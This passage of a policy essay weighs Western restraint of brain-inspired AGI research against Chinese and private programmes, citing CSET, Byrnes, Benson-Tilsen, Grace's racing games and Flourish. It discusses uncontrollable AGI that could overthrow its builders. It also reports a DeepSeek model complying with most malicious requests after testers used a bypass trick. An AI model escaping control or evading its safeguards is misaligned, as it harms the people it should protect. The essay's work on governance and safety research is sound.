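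China could almost certainly work out the brain's learning method given enough time. It has money, several hundred specialists and access to the same published neuroscience as everyone else. The important question for restraint is how soon China could do it, and CSET's studies offer little evidence on that. They count papers, institutes and official plans, none of which measures how close anyone is to finding the method. The 2020 study found no sign that a breakthrough was close.

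### What CSET recommends

Hannas and Chang warn about neglect and do not discuss whether the West should hold back brain research for safety. Their warning still applies fairly well to restraint, because China is left in much the same position whether Western funders ignore a line of research or refuse to pay for it.

They have repeatedly recommended that the US government and American institutions support several approaches to general AI, including those based on neuroscience, and that they monitor Chinese work. In 2022 they built a prototype "watchboard", a database of Chinese researchers, institutions and projects meant to help analysts spot advances early and perhaps forecast them. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas and colleagues recommended watching the city's project closely in case Beijing extends it to the rest of the country. By December 2025 they wanted the United States and its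 allies to monitor Chinese AI together, compare it with work elsewhere and benchmark Chinese laboratories' claims.

Hannas and colleagues argue that both sides of the usual American debate about an AGI race "miss the point", because influential Chinese scientists and policymakers see practical uses and AGI as parts of one project. One side cites China's programmes as a reason to speed up AGI research at home, and the other cites China's lead in practical applications as proof that American companies are chasing the wrong thing. Hannas and colleagues also object that talk of winning the race usually means spending more on large models, while approaches founded in neuroscience get little support.

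Only the advice to fund alternatives conflicts with restraint. Monitoring would be at least as useful to someone who favored restraint, since it is the only way to find out whether Chinese institutions were taking up research that Western ones had dropped.

### The investment case in *NeuroAI and Beyond*

Zador and colleagues argue for more public money mostly on scientific grounds. Today's AI handles the physical world poorly, stops learning once its training ends, and needs enormous amounts of energy and data. They think brains show how to fix all of these problems, but they doubt that industry will do the work, because companies gain more by improving the methods they already have. They say every major change of architecture in AI came from researchers who were free to explore alternatives, and they therefore call academic research a "strategic investment".

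National competitiveness comes up in a single sentence, which doesn't mention China. Nearly all of the case would still hold if every other country gave up brain-inspired AI.

They mostly ask for the groundwork of a field: doctoral programmes that train people in both neuroscience and engineering, fellowships that put AI researchers in neuroscience laboratories for one to three years, cheap access to chip fabrication for universities, and GPU clusters that industry no longer needs. Their larger goals begin with a rough working model of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons on neuromorphic hardware, which they consider feasible within five years. A primate version would follow at ten years and a functional model of the human brain at twenty.

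They value the human model partly as a source of design principles for AI that nobody can currently work out any other way. These are more or less the principles that Byrnes wants nobody to find. Both sides also expect cheaper AI to spread to more people. Zador and colleagues complain that the cost of AI limits who can build it and concentrates it in a few private organisations, and they hope for a machine that matches today's large clusters on less power than a household appliance. Byrnes fears that spread. The two sides disagree about whether it is good for many people to have powerful AI, and no fact about China would settle that.

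### If the builders can control it

If a brain-like AGI does what its builders want, it matters a great deal who they are. Anthropic makes this case most forcefully, arguing that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, that those people can refuse, and that powerful AI might remove the need for them. In Xinjiang, the Chinese state already uses facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data to control ethnic minorities. The Chinese military also buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that help coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls on them, but its point about human enforcers is still strong.

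Another concern is the AI's own values. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) notes that Chinese regulations require advanced AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Developers of language models mostly try to meet such rules by adjusting the model's answers after the main training. In Zhu's design, the AI would set its own tasks, and its built-in values would determine what it chose to explore and learn. BIGAI's test for general AI accordingly grades a system on several levels of personal, social and group values, as well as on vision, language and movement.

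CSET thinks such an AI would stay within limits the Party finds comfortable and reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". In the remarks CSET quotes, Zhu speaks more blandly of human values, the national economy and people's livelihood. CSET infers the link to Party doctrine, which is reasonable given the regulations.

It is unclear how long a Chinese lead would last. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute in Washington, doubts that either country can get far enough ahead to spread its values unchallenged. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. American engineers designed the internet to be open and hard to control, but China turned it into a tool for censorship and surveillance, so a technology doesn't keep the values of the place that invented it. CNAS adds that a country with AGI might not be able to turn it into wealth and power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly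 Illusion of Control* criticizes American policy for forming around a fear that China would gain "unspecified advantages" by being first.

A learning rule copied from the cortex would be especially hard to keep secret. Any country that obtained it could use it to train its own AI, whatever its politics. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. But if superintelligence followed the first impressive result as quickly as Byrnes expects, rivals might not have time to copy anything. Drexel's doubts about a decisive lead are based on language models, where Chinese laboratories have stayed only months behind, and that pattern may not hold for brain-inspired AI.

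### If nobody can control it

An AI that nobody controls would not serve the Communist Party any better than it would serve the United States. If it were strong enough to defeat any army, it could also overthrow the state that built it. If it were also as indifferent to human life as Byrnes expects, it would not matter which country built it.

To get a system that learns and sets its own tasks to keep Party values, Chinese researchers would have to solve much of the problem that Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to solve. If Zhu's method works, the fear of an AI forever loyal to the Party is at its strongest and the fear of extinction is much weaker. If the method fails, the values written into the system hardly matter, and the fear is of an AI that ignores everyone, including the Party.

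Who builds brain-like AGI first could still change the odds of keeping it under control, because some developers are more careful than others. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these tests only measured whether chatbots would help with malicious requests, and neither country has shown that it could control a brain-like AGI.

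Anthropic also argues that a close race makes companies on both sides skip precautions, and concludes that America should pull well ahead. But Chinese laboratories would also be under less pressure if the West left the race. They might use the extra time to be more careful, though no one knows whether they would.

The weak form of the third premise is that a Chinese-first AGI would be no safer. This is easy to accept, since there is no reason to expect Chinese developers to be better at control. The strong form, that it would be worse, depends on how likely developers are to control an AGI, and evidence about safety methods and laboratory practice can shift estimates of that. It also depends on a judgement about how much worse it would be to live under an AI that answered to Beijing than under one that answered to Washington or to an American company. People who agree on every fact could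 still differ on that judgement.

### What restraint would cost and buy

Western scientists who left the field would plausibly have less say in its norms and safeguards, which Zador and colleagues want the researchers building these systems to set while the field is still small. Anthropic similarly believes that talks with China on safety go best when America has a large lead.

Restraint might still achieve something, depending on how far apart the two sides are. Some invented dates for finding the brain's learning method show why.

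| Invented case | Without restraint | If the West stops | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| West five years ahead, China keeps its pace | West, year 10 | China, year 15 | 5 years |
| West five years ahead, China speeds up | West, year 10 | China, year 12 | 2 years |
| West five years ahead, China misses Western results | West, year 10 | China, year 18 | 8 years |
| West one year ahead, China keeps its pace | West, year 10 | China, year 11 | 1 year |
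| China five years ahead and keeps its pace | China, year 10 | China, year 10 | None |

If the West is well ahead, stopping delays the discovery by years but lets China make it. If China is already ahead, stopping doesn't change who makes the discovery or when, unless China was relying on Western results. The argument is strongest when the West is barely ahead, or when China would speed up enough to close most of the gap, because the West would then give up first place for only a short delay.

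The displacement argument depends on a premise about timing that its supporters rarely state. Even where the argument holds only in part, the delay from restraint has to be worth letting China build AGI first. For someone who expects the builders to stay in control, a five-year delay may not be worth an AGI that answers to Beijing. Byrnes expects the builders to lose control, in which case it makes almost no difference who builds it first.

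## The case for holding back even without agreement

Western neuroscientists publish what they find, so anyone who wants the West to stay ahead in brain-inspired AI has to explain how it could. Researchers in China can read a paper on how neurons in the cortex adjust their connections as easily as researchers in the West can. A Western group that gets a result first therefore helps its rivals too, and if the result is dangerous, it brings the danger closer no matter who uses it. A funder can slow everyone down a little, without anyone else's agreement, by no longer paying for such work.

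Holding back without agreement works only if other people would have used the missing results and would not soon have found them on their own.

### Partial copies of a brain

The fullest version of the argument is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a site for discussing AI risk. It probably dates from late 2026, since a commenter mentions an AI model released that November. The author is almost certainly Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, because the author's replies link to *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024), a page of Benson-Tilsen's short posts, and Byrnes mentions the author's part in a paper on logical induction that Benson-Tilsen co-wrote.

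A whole brain emulation would be a computer program that behaves just as a human does, even over long periods. Benson-Tilsen would welcome one because it would start out with human values, could make itself more intelligent, and could perhaps stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The problem is what researchers would produce while trying to build one.

Researchers will be able to copy some of what brains do long before they can copy all of it, because some parts of the brain are easier to reach than others, brain processes take anywhere from milliseconds to days, and every scanning method trades detail against coverage. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, emulations of fruit flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and researchers could then scale up the same technologies to mice and humans. Benson-Tilsen calls the intermediate products partial brain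 emulations. The term covers anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, as well as the tools for making such things.

Any brain emulation project that gets far will produce a partial emulation that can do something useful. AI developers will then take it, because finding uses for pieces of intelligence is their job and they are better at it than neuroscientists. They don't need the rest of the brain, because they can train the piece they have with ordinary machine learning, which makes it more capable without making it more human. Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would be "quite bad", and that a project that made real progress would most likely end up in that range.

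One way around this would be to copy a brain without trying to understand it, but tools that could copy a whole brain could copy a piece of cortex first. Another would be to leave out the slow changes by which neurons learn. The emulation might then match a person for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be about as useful as existing language models. A commenter proposed working up through animals, arguing that an emulated mouse would never turn into a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen replied that someone else could enlarge the emulated mouse's cortex and train it to do things no mouse can.

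Some people would certainly want partial results. Benson-Tilsen puts the funding of Flourish, the startup led by Thomas Reardon, at $500 million, and quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data that would help reveal the brain's "core algorithm". The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over a decade on brain research led by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, according to *Digital minds in 2025*. IFLScience's *YouTuber Uploads Digital Copy Of A Fly's Brain Into Minecraft* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a YouTuber put a copy of a fly's brain into a video game. This shows how easily digital brains can spread to people outside the field, though it did not improve anyone's AI.

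The historical record is less helpful because it is disputed. Benson-Tilsen's impression is that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, because brain emulation is not yet advanced enough to offer anything. Zador and colleagues see much more influence, and trace image recognition and attention in AI back to the brain. The argument has precedents if they are right, but is only a forecast if Benson-Tilsen is.

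The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives the same warning in *Whole brain emulation*, that emulation technology could help people build less safe kinds of AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes instead that emulations, even simplified ones, will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. If so, AI developers would gain little by borrowing from them. Benson-Tilsen has a good answer to people who want emulation for safety. They expect an emulated human to have abilities that AI lacks, so they can't also say that a half-finished emulation would have nothing worth taking. But this doesn't answer someone who thinks emulation is useless both for safety and for building AI.

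Neither Flourish nor Astera is Chinese. The danger Benson-Tilsen describes would exist even if China had no brain programmes, so the argument doesn't depend on what China does. But if a Chinese laboratory published a partial emulation, it would be supplying Western companies too. Western restraint reduces what Western scientists add to public knowledge, but it doesn't stop anyone from using that knowledge.

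### What medicine and safety research would lose

Benson-Tilsen opposes only work that noticeably reduces the protection we get from not knowing how the brain's algorithms work, and considers ordinary brain research "fairly unlikely" to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon. Benson-Tilsen also acknowledges that the essay's conclusion could be wrong if emulation is easy enough to reach in one leap, if partial emulations are harder to exploit than they look, or if a version that copied only the brain's electrical behaviour would be both easy and useful.

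How much patients lose depends on where a funder draws the line. *Consciousness and the Self*, a University of Southern California ethics paper, states that researchers pursue emulation mainly to understand and treat neurological illness. A researcher named Brown, quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks careful work on emulation could be tremendously valuable for neuroscience because it forces the field to face its hardest problems. A funder who refused only projects that aim to emulate a human brain, or to extract its learning algorithm, would give up some of these benefits and leave most medical research alone. But that research would go on producing better scanners and recordings, which people looking for the algorithm could use. A wider refusal would close off more of these routes, but it would also hurt patients.

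Restraint is harder to justify for safety research, because it would hinder researchers such as Byrnes. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) still treats the cortex's learning algorithm as central to the danger. Yet Byrnes argues for more connectomics in the comments beneath Benson-Tilsen's essay. He wants to understand the part of the brain that contains our innate drives, such as loneliness and compassion. He describes this part as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each doing something different. Laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which the work would take centuries. A wiring diagram would show which groups to study first, and knowing how evolution made people capable of kindness might help someone build an AI that is too.

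Byrnes thinks the same diagram would reveal little about the cortex. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and a diagram captures a single moment, so it doesn't directly show how the cortex changes as it learns, which is the dangerous secret.

Benson-Tilsen is wary of proposals that promise a lot of safety in return for a little extra progress towards AGI. He argues that many people have made this promise, that the results have been bad, and that grantmakers could not tell the good proposals from the harmful ones. Some proposals may be good, but in his view a funder who can't recognise them should fund something else. Byrnes replies that past failures are a reason to examine each argument harder, not to dismiss it unexamined. They disagree partly because Benson-Tilsen mostly wants to delay AGI, while Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it for ever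 and wants to be ready. Benson-Tilsen's rule suits a funder with no reliable way to judge proposals, but a funder with good advisers would lose the chance to support good ones by following it.

### Could the West do the work in secret?

Benson-Tilsen finds it implausible that a Western project could keep its lead and give nothing away by working in secret. Emulating a human brain would take a large organisation many years, and it would have to build and test partial emulations along the way even if it never published one. People leave and take methods with them. The knowledge that something can be done also spreads and encourages others to try. Benson-Tilsen would consider a secret project only if another group had already found the dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a finished AI. There would then be less left to leak, and a race to complete a human emulation might be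 worth the risk.

The same worry counts against publication restraint. If a laboratory that has published steadily on one mechanism of learning suddenly stops, rivals may conclude that it has found something. Physicists who withheld their results on nuclear fission in the 1940s ran this risk.

Western researchers would reveal more by going silent on a specific topic than on a broad one. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who led two of China's main brain programmes, were already looking for learning rules that a real brain could use, so they would learn little from a general Western announcement about the dangers of cortical learning, but they could learn a great deal from the absence of four papers on one type of synapse. Journals could hide the clue by delaying a whole field's papers, but this would do much more harm to science. Funding restraint has an advantage over withholding papers, because a project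 that never started leaves no gap in the literature.

### Whether racing pays

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, uses some simple games to test the idea that a country must race if its rival does. Katja Grace writes for AI Impacts, a research group. In the basic arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Then Grace adds a chance that building by anyone destroys everything, which costs both players ten. These are one player's expected results:

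| This player | Rival | No risk of catastrophe | 50 per cent risk | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Builds | Holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back | Builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player's best choice depends on the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is below 45 per cent, a player does best to build, whatever its rival does. Between 45 and 90 per cent, it does best to match its rival. Above 90 per cent, it does best to hold back even if its rival builds.

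This makes it harder to justify holding back alone. If a rival will build no matter what, holding back is the better choice only if the risk is above 90 per cent. The threshold is so high because, in the game, a second builder adds nothing to the danger the rival has already created.

Benson-Tilsen's argument suggests that joining in does add to the danger, because every project produces results that others can use. Suppose that each builder adds a separate 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing to the rival. If the rival builds, building too then scores −20 and holding back scores −19. A 10 per cent risk is now just enough to justify holding back alone. These numbers are invented, like Grace's, but they show that the two sides need to argue about how much extra danger a Western programme creates if a Chinese one is going ahead anyway.

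Grace also has a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AGI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into speed. A player's best move is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because half of the safety work carries over to the rival. This result depends on the rival using the work, which Grace assumes. It also supports moving scientists into safety research, which a funder does not do by cancelling grants.

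Even if restraint only postpones brain-like AGI, the time may be worth having. A year's delay gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction needs to be used well. Relations between governments change, and public opinion can shift within weeks, as it did in February 2020. Grace thinks people tend to treat any temporary delay as worthless. But restraint can also hold up work that would make AGI safer, which cancels part of the benefit. Byrnes thinks a rough map of a human brain's wiring might be ready in 2040 or 2050 if people develop the methods now, and that some safety research can't be sped up by adding more researchers later. A funder who delayed AGI by five years by cancelling that work might gain very little.

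### Races that start as beliefs

Sometimes one side starts a race because it believes the other already has. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. China's 2025 "AI+" policy does not mention AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind Transformer's article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

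Talk of an AI race does harm in China too. The US government opened its July 2025 AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. By the same reasoning, Western funders who visibly declined to pursue brain-like AGI would give those people an example to cite.

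This reply is weaker for brain-inspired AI than for AI in general. China's latest Five-Year Plan names a brain-inspired general intelligence system as a goal, and toning down American speeches would not remove that goal.

Restraint could also make false alarms more likely. Only people who work on cortical learning can judge whether a new Chinese paper on it is a breakthrough or a relabelled old idea. If the West stopped funding the field, its experts would retire or move to other subjects, and within a decade governments might be relying on press releases and rumours. A government in that position could easily panic and start a crash programme. Western governments could keep a small group of specialists to read and test foreign work. But it is hard to stay expert in a science without practising it, and specialists who practised it would make some of the discoveries that restraint was meant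 to prevent.

### Asking others to follow

A government that has already stopped funding research into brain-like AGI can ask others to stop more credibly than one that is still paying for it. In Grace's middle range, where each player does best by copying the other, its restraint could lead the rival to stop too, provided that the rival can see the restraint and agrees about the risk. A Chinese planner who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent would conclude from the same table that China should build.

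Grace also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree, and vice versa. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the belief that China would keep going if America slowed down one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. He may be right, but nobody has tested this with brain research.

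People who want AI development to stop generally don't think one country can stop it alone. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt and say more research is needed on how international it would have to be, and how soon. Their plan also relies heavily on tracking specialised chips, which would do little about an AI that someone could train on a gaming computer.

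A country that wanted others to follow would have to choose a form of restraint they could check. Withholding papers does the most to keep results from a rival, but outsiders can't tell it apart from a secret programme. Refusing grants is easier to check because public funders publish what they pay for. Beijing would still have to rely on the West's assurances about private companies, and it would have good reason to doubt them while Flourish and Astera are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on brain research.

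## The case for steering the research instead of restraining it

Western governments and foundations can refuse grants, but they can't keep private donors and investors from paying for the same research. Some people who worry about brain-like AGI therefore think restraint is too hard to achieve even in the West. They would instead speed up the brain research that could make AI safer, so that it finishes before the research that makes AI more powerful. The general strategy is called differential technology development.

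Byrnes has made the fullest case for steering brain research instead of restraining it. He wants AGI to arrive later, and he hopes that the people studying how the cortex learns will keep failing, at least until someone has a better plan for making brain-like AGI safe. But he doubts that anybody can slow them down much.

### Why Byrnes expects little from restraint

Byrnes worries about researchers who build toy models and post their papers and code online. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that discussing regulation is a waste of time, even if it were a good idea. He adds in a footnote that governments keep nuclear secrets out of public archives, but he finds it hard to imagine them treating papers about toy models the same way. The United States once restricted exports of an algorithm, but by his account it spread anyway and the courts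 found the restrictions unconstitutional. He does favour modest government action, such as announcing that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

Byrnes expects only a little more from persuasion. Most public campaigning against AGI is about large language models, so researchers trying to replace them can claim to be on the campaigners' side. He thinks almost everyone doing the most dangerous research already describes it in words that suggest safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability", and that they generally mean it. He imagines the campaigners replying that they warned about AGI in general for decades and nobody listened until they could point to chatbots, and he admits he doesn't know how to answer that. He still thinks it is worthwhile to teach people about the risks of other kinds of AI, because doing so would delay AGI slightly and strengthen safety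 research.

He has tried to persuade the AI researcher Dileep George, among others, and addressed a post to him arguing that AGI safety needs planning well ahead. In February 2026, McCaleb announced that George was leaving Google DeepMind to run Astera's brain-inspired AGI research.

Byrnes's doubts about regulation concern laws, and a funder can turn down a grant without a law. Those doubts count against withholding funding mainly because toy models are cheap enough that someone with a salary and a few chips can carry on without the grant.

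Large brain maps are expensive. The map of the fruit fly brain needed three unusual funders at once, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scientists imaged the brain, an American intelligence research agency paid for mapping tools, and the US government's BRAIN Initiative supported the analysis. If one of them had declined, there might be no map yet. Byrnes's main proposal is therefore about work that funders can influence, since they have much more say over which parts of the brain scientists map than over who experiments with learning rules.

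### Mapping the drives before the learning method

Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, chiefly the cortex, and a part that supplies its goals, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He wants scientists to understand the second part first, ideally long before the first. If they understood the learning part first, somebody would have a working brain-like learner and might want to make it compassionate, but wouldn't know how evolution made people compassionate.

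Neuroscience is currently on track for the opposite order. Byrnes estimates that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the learning side, and he thinks the cortex is also the easier problem because its structure is much the same throughout. Scientists have studied the hypothalamus's hunger circuits closely because of obesity, but many of its other circuits aren't linked to a well-funded disease.

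He argues that more wiring maps would help to correct this, because a map of the hypothalamus is more useful than a map of the cortex. The connections in an adult cortex largely reflect what that animal happened to learn. They resemble the finished parameters of a language model, and it would be hard to work out the training procedure from those alone. Much of the wiring in the hypothalamus is innate, so a map of it comes closer to showing the mechanism.

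The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone supports this programme in the magazine Asterisk. He cites a 2023 study in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits Byrnes's division, since evolution would need many specialised parts to build specific drives and fewer to build a general learner. Another laboratory has identified the circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company.

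Researchers don't yet understand how such circuits could produce human social feelings. A person can feel shame in front of an admired colleague, but the idea of a colleague is learned, so no inborn circuit can be wired in advance to recognize it in the cortex. Byrnes suggests that other circuits learn to predict the inborn circuits' responses, and so connect new ideas to old reactions. For example, a baby laughs at peekaboo because it senses a hint of danger while feeling safe, and over the years the same reaction becomes attached to jokes. Marblestone thinks testing this theory would take enormous mapping projects and more than a few years. He also warns that whatever steers a human brain might not steer a superintelligence.

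Marblestone and Byrnes disagree about how much AI still has to gain from the cortex. Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered learning rules and mostly lack good training signals. If so, discovering how the cortex learns would add less to AI's power than Byrnes fears, and mapping brains would be even safer than Byrnes thinks.

The most serious objection to his plan is that the people who pay for maps of the cortex often want its algorithms. IARPA, the American intelligence research agency that helped with the fly map, sponsored MICrONS, a programme that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) gives the programme's purpose as "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain", so that computers could recognise objects after seeing few examples. The Allen Institute's *Attempting the impossible* reports that the map, combined with recordings of the cells'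 activity, is starting to reveal those algorithms. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* reports that researchers already use the fly map in neuromorphic computing. Even E11 Bio, a mapping group that Byrnes supports, expects to make connectomics 100 times cheaper and lists "neuro-inspired computing" among the fields that will benefit.

Byrnes answers that more maps of the cortex would probably reveal little more about it, since the cubic-millimetre map and a huge literature are already published, whereas most of the hypothalamus is close to unexplored.

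This is a good answer for maps like the existing ones, but it is less convincing if the price falls 100-fold. Slicing a brain destroys it, so nobody can map the same mouse twice, but a laboratory that could afford fifty maps could compare mice that had learned a task with mice that hadn't. The differences would be evidence about how connections change, which is what Byrnes wants to keep hidden. A funder who accepts his argument would do better to pay for maps of the hypothalamus than for cheaper mapping in general. But that rule is hard to follow, because Byrnes would most like a human map, in case human social drives differ even from a chimpanzee's, and a human map isn't feasible without much cheaper tools.

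### Flourish and the private money

Flourish, a New York startup, is betting that maps of the cortex will reveal how the cortex learns. It came out of secrecy in June 2026 with $500 million and a valuation of $2.5 billion. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Bezos, Amazon's founder, supplied about a fifth of the money and that the other investors include Google Ventures, Lux Capital and Catalio, a healthcare fund. Thomas Reardon, who created Internet Explorer before becoming a neuroscientist, founded the company in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Hoodline's *Bezos Bets Big on Secretive SoHo Lab Chasing 50-Watt AI Brain* (2026), a local news story written partly with AI, reports that the company had hired about two dozen neuroscientists and AI researchers by the end of March.

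Reardon wants to build an artificial brain that runs on 50 watts or less. By the company's figures, a data-centre graphics chip uses about 30 times as much power as a human brain, or roughly 600 watts, so the target is a twelfth of that. A system that met it could run on the cheap hardware that worries Byrnes. But it might still be expensive to train, and Byrnes's argument depends on both training and running being cheap.

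The company plans to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that many scientists think are important to how the cortex processes information. It hopes to turn what it learns into new algorithms, not new chips, according to The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think*. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, which is about the earliest date Byrnes considers likely. Before then, it wants consumer devices to run a model that keeps learning after its release, and it is in talks with a chipmaker about a processor for it.

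There are good reasons to doubt the timetable. When the company was raising the money, The Next Web pointed out that it had no product, working model or benchmark result, and that investors were betting on Reardon's record. That record is impressive, but it is in a different subject. Reardon's last company, which Meta bought in 2019, made a wristband that reads nerve signals, and building one doesn't require a theory of cortical learning.

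Even so, Flourish has more money than most public programmes could offer for this kind of research. MICrONS, the closest comparison, received $100 million over five years, according to the encyclopaedia article *MICrONS*. The BRAIN Initiative has $429 million for fiscal 2026 alone (Cummings 2026, *BRAIN Initiative Surges 33% to $429M as Cures Act Funding Kicks In*), but it funds many kinds of neuroscience besides work related to AI. Flourish will presumably spread its $500 million over several years, so the government still spends more on neuroscience overall, but Flourish can put all of its money into one question.

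Its idea also came from public research. Catalio's co-founder George Petrocheilos told the news site citybiz that the concept derived from MICrONS, which Jacob Vogelstein conceived and led before starting Catalio. The jobs site Simplify reproduces the citybiz report on its *Flourish AI* page.

This is not displacement in the strict sense, because no public funder gave up research on cortical learning out of caution and left Flourish to take it over. But it shows how easily displacement could happen, because Flourish already has the money, the staff and much the same goal, and could take over the work if public funders withdrew now.

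American public funding is shrinking anyway, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The BRAIN Initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023 and will lose $195 million in fiscal 2027, when one source of its money ends, according to The Transmitter. The number of neuroscience grants awarded in the United States fell by 37 per cent in one year. The Transmitter attributes this partly to a policy of paying for several years of a grant at once, so spending probably fell by less. A neuroscientist who can't get a grant might well apply to a company like Flourish, but the figures don't show whether anyone has.

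Where displaced research went would affect who could see it. Astera promises to share its results, data, code and methods, so anything it took over from a university would still be available in China. Flourish's investors, however, have an obvious interest in keeping a working algorithm to themselves. Public restraint might therefore reduce spillover while barely affecting the research itself, and outsiders would know less about how close Flourish was to succeeding.

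### When AI does the research

The discovery may come from an AI company rather than from neuroscientists. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Such a company could have AI agents read the published neuroscience, propose learning rules and test them on a computer, without a microscope or a neuroscience grant. A limit on brain research would slow this work only to the extent that the agents needed new brain data.

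In 2025 Byrnes didn't expect language models to find the new method on their own. He thought they would help as search engines and programming tools do, but would never become independent researchers like people. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics, as Zador and colleagues grant, which search engines can't do.

A mathematician knows exactly what needs proving, whereas nobody can specify in advance what a correct theory of the cortex would look like. But an AI company needs only a learning method that works, not a correct theory, and it can test a candidate method by running it.

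Byrnes also says he isn't sure he would care if language models made the discovery, because his main concern is what happens after it. But whether they make it matters a good deal to anyone considering restraint. Running thousands of AI agents takes a lot of chips, so the search might happen in large data centres, which governments can at least find. Governments would then have more influence over the discovery than they have over scattered researchers with toy models. They would lose most of that influence once the method became public, if it really ran on a gaming computer.

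Automation could also make the order of discoveries worse. AI can test learning rules in software, but work on innate drives needs animals, tissue and microscope time. AI will speed up some of that work too, especially the slow job of correcting errors in brain maps, but probably not as much. Byrnes also doesn't think safety researchers can wait for brain-like AI to help them. He argues that by the time it could contribute, turning it into a superintelligence would be easier than making it safe. This strengthens the case for collecting data on the hypothalamus now, because AI can't easily speed up the experiments.

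### Whether steering escapes displacement

Steering has a large practical advantage over restraint because one willing funder can start it, while restraint fails if enough other people continue the research. A foundation that pays for a map of the hypothalamus gets it whatever Flourish or the Chinese Academy of Sciences does, and if the foundation publishes the map, developers in both countries can use it.

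Steering avoids displacing work only if the money is new. If a funder pays for research on the hypothalamus by cancelling projects on cortical learning, those cancellations are a form of funding restraint, and someone else may take on the projects. The supply of scientists is also limited, so when a neuroscientist moves from studying the cortex to studying the hypothalamus, another laboratory, in the West or in China, may take up the work they leave.

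Even with new money, other programmes decide for themselves what to study first. Xu Bo and Pu Muming want learning rules for AI, and Flourish has much the same aim. Better knowledge of innate drives would not slow any of them down, and shared mapping tools might speed them up. Foreign programmes can make the benefit of steering arrive too late, though they can't cancel it by taking over abandoned work.

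How much that matters depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the world would otherwise discover the cortex's learning method in 15 years and understand human social drives in 30, and a mapping programme cut those times to 13 and 15 years. Knowledge of the drives would then arrive two years after the learning method instead of 15, and much of it would be available in time. But brain-like AGI would also become possible two years sooner. Byrnes would probably accept that trade. Benson-Tilsen, who mostly wants more time and distrusts promises of safety in exchange for a little progress, probably wouldn't.

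Developers would also have to use the knowledge well. Understanding how compassion evolved would help someone who wanted to build a compassionate AI, but it might also help a government build one that was loyal to its leaders. A loyal AI would still be an improvement for people who mainly fear an AI that nobody controls, but it might be worse for those who mainly fear one that the Chinese government controls.

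The shortage of time is harder to solve. Some years ago, an engineer at the Princeton laboratory that led the fly map told Byrnes that a complete wiring map of a mouse brain was possible in roughly a decade, but that this was somewhat optimistic. If Flourish found its algorithm on schedule, in about 2031, there might still be no such map for a mouse, let alone a human.

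## How far Chinese work depends on Western research

Western funding restraint would set China back only if Chinese laboratories lost more from having fewer Western results to use than they gained from taking over cancelled projects. There is a good deal of evidence about their use of Western research, though most of it covers Chinese science or AI as a whole. There is almost no evidence about how much of the cancelled work they would take over.

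### What Chinese researchers said in 2020

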